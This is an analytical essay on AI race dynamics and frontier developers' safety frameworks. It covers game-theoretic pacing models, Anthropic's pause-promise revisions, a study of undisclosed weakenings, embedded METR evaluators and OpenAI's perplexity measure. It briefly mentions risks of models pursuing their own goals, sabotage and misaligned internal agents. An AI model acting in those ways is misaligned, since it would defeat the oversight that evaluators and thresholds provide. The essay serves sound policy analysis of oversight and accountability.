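If all three laboratories immediately published every capability finding, both causes would disappear, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan finds that they would then slow to the common pace. Real laboratories, however, publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that criminals misuse the findings.

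In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. A laboratory can't slow down only while the others do, so it can't use the plans that sustain pacing between the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 57 percent figure is therefore a good reason to worry about a limit that one company adopts unconditionally, but it is little evidence about a conditional limit.

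### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Developers usually justify a pause by saying that it gives safety research time to catch up. Nobody knows how much protection a month of that research provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks which limits would still guarantee anything if the research protected much less than people hope. The scenario is again the 18-month race with a 75 percent risk. Gan sets the expected productivity of safety research so that an extra year of it before the race begins in earnest would reduce the risk to 40 percent.

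The paper compares six rules. A rule that fixes how a developer uses its computing power guarantees when models arrive, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes. A ceiling on risk guarantees that the risk stays below a set level, but how soon models arrive depends on that research. The last column below gives the worst case, in which safety research achieves nothing. The two kinds of pause share a row because in that case it makes no difference whether the freed computing power goes to customers or to safety research.

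| Rule | What it guarantees | Change in catastrophe risk if safety research is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | Arrival dates | Up 5.4 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | Arrival dates | Down 4.7 points |
| Capability research may use only models at least 21 months old | Arrival dates | Up 16.8 points |
| More safety research, at customers' expense | Arrival dates, with no delay | None |
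| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | The hazard, but not the dates | Developer can never finish within the ceiling |

Slowing down can raise the risk because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. The early pause is an exception because the model on hold is still fairly harmless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This assumes that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous. Even then, if safety research is useless, a pause that starts after about month 13 of the 18 raises the risk.

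Restricting research to older models does worst because it causes most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a very short version of this rule. A wait that short can do little harm, but Gan's result is a reason not to assume that a longer one is always safer, because the extra time has to be used for useful safety work.

A different weakness of the ceiling is that it causes a longer delay if productivity is lower than expected. Keeping to it delays development by 12 months at the expected productivity, 25 months at half that, and 52 months at a quarter. A company that expects a rival to catch up within a year would be under great pressure to abandon the ceiling long before the delay ended.

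A developer might want to promise both a ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. This would take about 17 months at the expected productivity if the developer put all its computing power into safety. The developer has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the maximum delay of 12. If productivity is below 17/30, or 0.57, of the expected level, the developer cannot keep both promises under any rule.

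One plan works from 0.69 upwards. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the schedule takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the developer gives the rest to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. A government might conceivably order this, but it is very hard to imagine a company volunteering.

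Gan also tests ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum shares for safety and customers lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, and so does a pause that moves researchers' computing power into safety, by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. For a developer that doesn't know how productive its safety work will be, moving resources into safety early is therefore more dependable. However, Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rule and treats the rival only as a deadline, so these results show what a limit would achieve if kept.

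### How well real developers fit the models

Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms, but Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies all develop advanced models. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk from racing is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A pause that needs every developer to take part also suffers from the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because a single developer that sees no need for it can make it fail. Suppose the hazard is high enough to justify pacing, but each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. Two developers would both see the need 49 percent of the time, but five would all see it only 17 percent of the time.

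In these models, a disaster also ruins all the firms together. That fits a loss of control over AI that leaves nobody in business, but it fits most accidents poorly, because they hurt customers or strangers while the developer carries on, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. If only one disaster in four ended a firm's profits, a hazard of 0.2 would affect its decisions only as much as a hazard of 0.05. In the worked example, that is enough to make two firms race when they would otherwise pace. Making developers pay for harm to others would give them more reason to pace.

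The firms are also assumed to see how far their rivals have come and to know exactly where the safety level is. In practice, developers can see each other's released models but know much less about each other's training runs or internal use, and nobody has a reliable measure of the safety level. Two honest companies could therefore disagree about whether one had broken a promise to stay below it. If they planned to race forever after any violation, that misunderstanding would start a permanent race. A limit on something measurable, such as the start date of a training run, avoids this problem but is less closely related to the danger.

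Finally, a firm's choice depends on how high it believes the hazard is. Over 18 months, a 75 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of about 0.92 a year, and a 5 percent risk to about 0.03. With the example's cutoff of 0.1, a firm that believed the first figure would want to pace, and one that believed the second would want to race. Experts disagree by about this much. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe, though not for this scenario. The models also leave out a belief a developer may hold, that AI is dangerous in other people's hands but fairly safe in its own. This belief gives even a frightened company a reason to stay ahead.

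Firms also have to assess each other's judgement. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and if it is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. Endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely only when trust is high. Rivals' releases during the 2026 pauses can't have increased trust much, even if the companies had planned them beforehand. A company that wants others to join its next pause could tell them early enough for them to change their plans, and publish the evidence that worried it.

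## Rewriting a commitment when it begins to bind

A developer that wants to keep up with its rivals can publish a new policy without its earlier limit if nobody outside the company has to approve the change. No one can then accuse it of a violation. Anthropic, the first AI company to publish a safety framework, promised in 2023 to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. It softened the promise in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026.

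### Anthropic's promise to pause, version by version

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models (training larger and more capable ones), delay their release, or both, whenever it could build models faster than it could provide the safeguards they needed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. A competitor merely having weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

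The second version, from October 2024, replaced the general promise to pause with a more flexible one. If a model needed the third level of safeguards (ASL-3) and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, Zhu (2026) found that Anthropic's account of the revision did not identify this weakening. Anthropic wrote in its list of changes, which is still part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

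Anthropic kept some duty to pause in the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient protection. It also promised that if early tests showed a model in training matched one that already needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place.

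The second version also widened the exception into a general competitor clause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

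In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. An appendix now sets out what the company promises in relation to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
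| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A highly capable model is one that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

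None of these promises requires a delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. That may well be the usual case, since Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The rewrite also changed the default when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the second version, the duty to pause applied unless the company had grounds to use the competitor clause, whereas under the third, Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Developers reveal little about their unreleased models, so this change could matter more than the wording of any single promise.

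### Later versions and a moving threshold

The April revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company may consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. By July, a further revision had changed this to "would strongly consider pausing". The wording is useful as a statement of attitude, but neither version gave Anthropic a new duty, because a company is always free to stop its own work.

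The changes to the research threshold matter more in practice because they determine which models count as highly capable, and so when the promises to delay apply. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic explained in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with what it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

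In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again. It would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. But a company whose human researchers were running out of ideas could depend heavily on AI to maintain its pace without meeting this part of the definition.

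METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used a different comparison from the policy's, but the result is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could decide whether it has been crossed, a judgement Anthropic makes itself.

### Would a pause only help less careful rivals?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one developer cannot make AI safe by stopping. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Gan's model of three laboratories gives the argument some support. In the model, a laboratory that nearly halts while the others do not loses almost all chance of winning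 the race, and the risk of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

Critics object that when a developer speeds up to match a careless rival, it becomes less careful itself, so the world gains less from its staying ahead. The objection is strong but incomplete, because two companies moving at the same speed can still spend very different amounts on security and testing.

Williams and Freund point out that a pause could also credibly signal that the danger is serious, and might persuade governments to act. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about if-then commitments before joining Anthropic and leading the rewrite, expects the opposite in the current political climate. He thinks a company that stopped alone would look deluded and over-alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. When they wrote, no frontier developer had tried a substantial pause of this kind.

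The argument also doesn't show why Anthropic had to remove the promise, because the competitor clause already allowed it to continue if a careless rival was close. To justify removing the promise, Anthropic needed a reason why using that clause would be worse than having no general promise.

### Do costly thresholds discourage honest testing?

Anthropic answers in part that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. If crossing a threshold could mean stopping for a year, everyone involved would be tempted to conclude that the model had not quite crossed it. Williams and Freund add that using the competitor clause would have created a similar temptation to argue that Anthropic was adding little to the danger its rivals had already created.

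Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within about two years. Those thresholds were widely understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. He thought Anthropic could not do this in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Anthropic also cites a report in which RAND, a policy research organisation, calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

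Ambiguous evidence makes it more tempting to rewrite a commitment. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

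A similar difficulty arose shortly before the rewrite. One threshold in the old policy was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. The new policy took effect fourteen days later without that threshold or its requirement.

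The timing looks bad, but Anthropic avoided little work this way. It had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 on the day of its decision.

Anthropic is probably right about the temptation to understate a model's capabilities, but it could have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty makes it easier to report danger honestly, but it also removes the protection that the report was supposed to trigger. Some of the temptation also remains, because calling a model highly capable can still oblige Anthropic to delay it or to submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review.

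Developers sometimes act cautiously even when crossing a threshold brings burdensome requirements. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in 2025, it found the burden reasonable, whereas the next level might have required a long halt. Thresholds therefore seem to start discouraging caution when the burden of admitting danger becomes very large.

### Are achievable goals better than promises a company will not keep?

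Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the competitor clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They consider the last option the most honest. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and a report, published every three to six months, on the overall risk from its models. The reports also cover some models that only its staff can use. The roadmap includes goals such as keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress but does not call the goals hard commitments. By April, it said it had met two of them by launching a set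 of unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies.

Karnofsky believes goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. His example is Anthropic's ASL-3 protection against jailbreaks, which required many departments to cooperate. He doubts the company would have achieved it without something like the old policy. But he says goals that nobody thinks the company can reach distort its priorities and its assessment of risk.

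Setting achievable goals is good advice for managing a company, but what is achievable depends on what the company is willing to spend, and the danger might require more. Launching a research project is also much easier than securing model weights, so progress on the roadmap could look good while the gap between safeguards and capabilities widens. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its risk reports when it thinks its models pose significant risks, which is better than false reassurance but would not stop those models.

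Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They argue that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments with little sacrifice, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. They add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the obstacle really is a lack of coordination.

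### Can a promise bind the person who may cancel it?

Some critics say Anthropic was never committed to pausing. If it can delete its promise to pause when the condition for pausing is met, then whether it pauses depends only on what its leaders want at the time. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy firmly bound the company. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the promise.

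Karnofsky replies that he always expected the first version to change fundamentally, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He has seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise, but he wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of being unilateral. Williams and Freund agree that many people got this impression and say Anthropic failed to correct it.

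The critics are right about the most demanding part of the promise, since Anthropic removed it before it had ever led to a pause. But their principle is too strong as a general rule. Even when a company could cancel a promise, it may keep it because cancelling would be embarrassing, require the board's approval and upset staff. Those pressures can be enough to make it build better safeguards, as seems to have happened with ASL-3, but not enough to make it stop for a year. Anthropic also need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning or chance to object.

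Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The decision supports Karnofsky's claim that the company had not decided to continue regardless of the risk. He had written that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, though he opposed promising one in advance.

The delay also weakens the broad form of Anthropic's argument. If the company could stop alone for six weeks while Google released new models, it could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for at least that long. Its 14-day wait between models is a small promise of this kind.

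The critics think the delay proves little, because Anthropic chose when it would start and will decide whether to extend it. The old promise would have required a halt for as long as the safeguards were missing, and a voluntary six-week delay doesn't show that the company would accept one lasting a year. Karnofsky says he has a private document listing the sort of circumstances that would call for a unilateral pause. If Anthropic published a list like that, outsiders could compare it with what the company does next.

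### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Zhu describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their frameworks but added provisions about competitors in 2025. The provisions differ mainly in what a competitor must do before the developer may relax its own limits.

| Policy | What allows the developer to relax |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless bad actor |
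| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No particular event; the company may consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because everyone can see when a rival releases a model, though they may still disagree about how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are comparable. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause, the company could have acted on a belief about what a rival was about to do. Google DeepMind can let competitors' existing models influence its decision at any time, even if no rival has done anything new. OpenAI's clause is therefore the most likely to deter rivals from abandoning their own limits, because it depends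 on what they do.

Google DeepMind's provision relies on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If four companies already sell models that help attackers write malicious software, a fifth may add very little danger. But each of the five could then say truthfully that withdrawing its own model would hardly help, even if withdrawing all five would help a great deal. Clauses like OpenAI's could also lead companies to relax their safeguards one after another. One careless release would let a second company lower its safeguards, and a third could then cite both to justify lowering its own.

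Developers can make these clauses harder to abuse by committing to explain any use of them. When Karnofsky and METR first proposed such policies in 2023, they suggested that a company using its escape clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because there may be no single moment when a model becomes clearly dangerous. The clause could still require a company to say what its rival did, which safeguard it is relaxing in response and when it will restore it.

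### What changed in twelve revisions

Anthropic's rewrite attracted attention because the company explained it at length. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks line by line and found that many other changes pass without comment. The study covers every public version that Zhu could retrieve from twelve developers, 43 files in all, along with whatever each company published about its revisions. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version.

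Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, counting a commitment again each time a company revised the document containing it. The commitments ranged in firmness from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what a test result would lead to.

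Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. The companies also added 173 commitments. If each addition counts as a strengthening, slightly more than half of all changes made the frameworks stronger. The 75 percent figure covers only changes to existing commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Counts alone can't show whether they did, because one promise to halt training may matter more than twenty promises to write reports.

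Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each change. xAI had published no such account for any of its four revisions, so these figures cover the other eight pairs:

| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general subject, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
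| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

The share of changes that were hidden is 64 percent on the strict reading, which requires that readers be told the direction of a change, and 30 percent on the lenient reading, which requires only a mention of the general subject. One change by Microsoft counts as hidden only on the strict reading. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, changed this to every twelve, and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence". Readers would have to compare the documents to learn whether the discussions had become more or less frequent.

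On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were hidden. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but were less likely to say that they had weakened something than that they had strengthened it. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives. The people who write these accounts may be more interested in the new measures they have worked on.

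Anthropic's 2026 rewrite illustrates this mixture. The company announced that it was giving up commitments to act regardless of what others did. But 58 of the 86 material changes were hidden on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic's account did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but did not for this one, which was the largest.

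The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of its author, Zhu. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu checked and corrected the results. Later checks also used Claude models, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies studied. Codings by two further models largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but matched much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

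The lenient figure is especially sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that most altered promises became weaker is more dependable. On a sample of fifty commitments, the two other models' estimates of the share of weakenings were 77 and 78 percent, compared with Zhu's 85.

### What happened when promises fell due

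A company can also fail to keep a promise it has not changed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had frameworks in place that month. xAI published a draft on the opening day, but Zhu's records show no version that was not labelled a draft until 20 August, more than six months later. Outsiders can check whether a framework was published on time, but they cannot see many of the tests and security measures that the frameworks promise.

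Anthropic has disclosed some failures of that second kind. In October 2024, when it published its second version, Anthropic reviewed its first year and listed several cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy. In two of them, it changed the requirement it had missed:

| Requirement in 2023 | What happened | Requirement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | Test every six months |
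| Allow a sixfold margin between tested models and the next danger level | Tests in one field were not designed to establish it | Make an informal estimate instead |

The company had also run certain tests without some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and it had replaced some specified test tasks without first updating the policy. It judged that none of these shortfalls had created more than a minimal safety risk.

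Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that its testing was three days late, which nobody outside the company would have discovered. But a short grace period would have solved that problem, and the company instead doubled the interval between tests to six months. It explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to hurry when they could have been improving their methods. This may be true, but people who found the old schedule inconvenient would be expected to give the same explanation.

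Besides the six-month schedule, Anthropic had required new tests whenever a model was notably more capable, measured by a fourfold increase in effective computing power. SaferAI had given Anthropic full marks for combining the two rules. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a risk report every three to six months. Zhu notes that the company announced the new timetable without saying it had dropped the computing rule.

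### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

A company can have a good reason to weaken a commitment. Tests sometimes turn out to be badly designed, and a company that refused to correct them would keep its promise but reduce safety. A reader can learn more about a revision by comparing what the old and new policies would require in the same event.

In March, Larkfield's model broke into six simulated networks when the limit was three. Suppose that in April Larkfield raises the limit to eight, explaining that the simulations were too easy. It may be right about the simulations, but the change removes the halt that the old policy required. Larkfield could show good faith by first completing the halt required by the March result and applying the new limit only to models it had not yet begun to train.

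By this standard, Anthropic's rewrite is less damning than its critics suggest, because no model is known to have required a halt in February 2026. But it is not entirely reassuring, because the company had just said it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds.

Another test of a revision is whether the company could have given the same reason for it when it made the promise. Anthropic learned from experience that laboratory trials could finish too late to show whether a model was dangerous, which is a good reason to reconsider a threshold based on such evidence. But the risk that a careless rival would overtake a cautious developer was already well known in 2023, when Karnofsky and METR suggested escape clauses to deal with it. That risk suggests Anthropic should have qualified its promise more clearly from the start. It doesn't explain why a change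 was justified in 2026 in particular, unless the company had begun to expect that it would soon have to pause.

Vague verbs in a list of changes are another warning sign. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the number from its threshold for AI research. Words such as "sharpened", "adjusted" and "clarified" can describe either tightening or loosening a commitment, so readers need to compare the old and new versions to tell which happened.

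That comparison requires a copy of the old text, and the text can change without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The earlier file covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones in existence, while the new one covered only models that exceeded them.

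## Making a limit that others can check and rely on

A company that can rewrite its own limit can still make that limit harder to break. It can let outsiders monitor its compliance, promise to keep the limit for as long as its rivals keep theirs, sign a public pledge or accept a law. By December 2026, Anthropic had given outside evaluators access, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. OpenAI had proposed a measure that rivals could use to set a shared limit, but had not said where the limit should be.

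### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors and could leak it, but that it generally tries to share such details when they matter enough.

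Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything. When a company announces an outside review, readers therefore have reason to find out who decides what is made public.

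If Anthropic broke one of its limits, METR could make the breach public, but it could not fine the company or stop a training run. That disclosure would probably hurt Anthropic more than a critic's suspicion would, because METR would have seen the records. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, but people would notice.

Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Unlike a bank, Anthropic also chooses who examines it. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating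 AI development amid slowdown calls*, but companies give it free use of their models.

Even this much took some bargaining. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He has a point about the wording, but for checking a pause, a record of which chips were running and when matters much more than a model's architecture.

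In October, OpenAI had still only promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR and Redwood Research had already done their pilot review there.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic cut

On 5 November METR published the results of a separate investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR measured the doubling in Anthropic's pace against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

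Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in informal polls and interviews, where those using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's review shows why an outside check is useful. It considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speedup can differ from the company's.

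The finding matters for Anthropic's policy, which defines a "highly capable" model partly by whether AI has doubled progress. Suppose that progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the rise. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by roughly 1.7, just short of a doubling. If progress actually rose to 3, the same arithmetic gives 2.1. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the report and the policy show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published numbers aren't enough to settle this. METR's baseline period already included some help from AI, and correcting for that would raise the figure, but Anthropic could still fall under the policy's exception for steady progress.

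Better evidence exists, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to its policy.

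The roadmap argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. Redaction had hardly been a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from cases it noted explicitly, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Companies seem to redact more when the subject is how fast they are moving and why, which is the subject that matters most for a limit on speed. A government institute could check this evidence without helping any competitor if it kept the evidence secret.

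METR seems willing to embarrass Anthropic, which it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey.

### Holding for as long as rivals hold

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms suggests that a company could gain from revealing its internal progress if its rivals respond by holding back. None of the pauses of 2026 used this approach. Anthropic comes closest by promising in its policy to match careful competitors' safeguards, but it doesn't name the competitors, and nobody has agreed to supply the evidence about them.

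A usable version would be more specific. For example, Larkfield, the invented developer, might promise not to begin its next pretraining run before 1 June as long as four named rivals don't begin theirs. Someone would have to be able to detect the start of a run at any of the five companies quickly enough that cheating gains little. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a new run, or one could start a large run in April and call it an experiment. Embedded evaluators could check for new runs and tell the other companies only whether one had begun, without revealing trade secrets.

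False alarms are a serious problem even among honest companies. Suppose that Larkfield gets a report on each of its four rivals every three months, and each report has a 5 percent chance of wrongly announcing a breach. Over a year, with sixteen reports, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^16 = 56%

If the promise lapses for good at the first reported breach, a false report will more likely than not end it within a year, even if everyone keeps it. Requiring a second evaluator to confirm the breach cuts that chance to about 4 percent, provided the two make their mistakes independently. However, more real breaches will then go unconfirmed. If each evaluator detects 80 percent of them, both will detect only 64 percent.

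Others can observe the start of a training run fairly easily, but it is a poor predictor of how dangerous the model will be. A limit on capability would track the danger more closely, but rivals would need to agree on how to measure capability.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well the model did on the tokens that actually came. For a text of *N* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

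log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Here are two made-up models reading the same four tokens:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to token 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Probability given to token 2 | 40% | 50% |
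| Probability given to token 3 | 25% | 40% |
| Probability given to token 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Log-perplexity | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 2.66 | 2.11 |

OpenAI's scores since the first ChatGPT all fall within a range about as wide as this difference, small as it looks. Some of the scores in the next table come from the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column shows the constant probability that would produce each score, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

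| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

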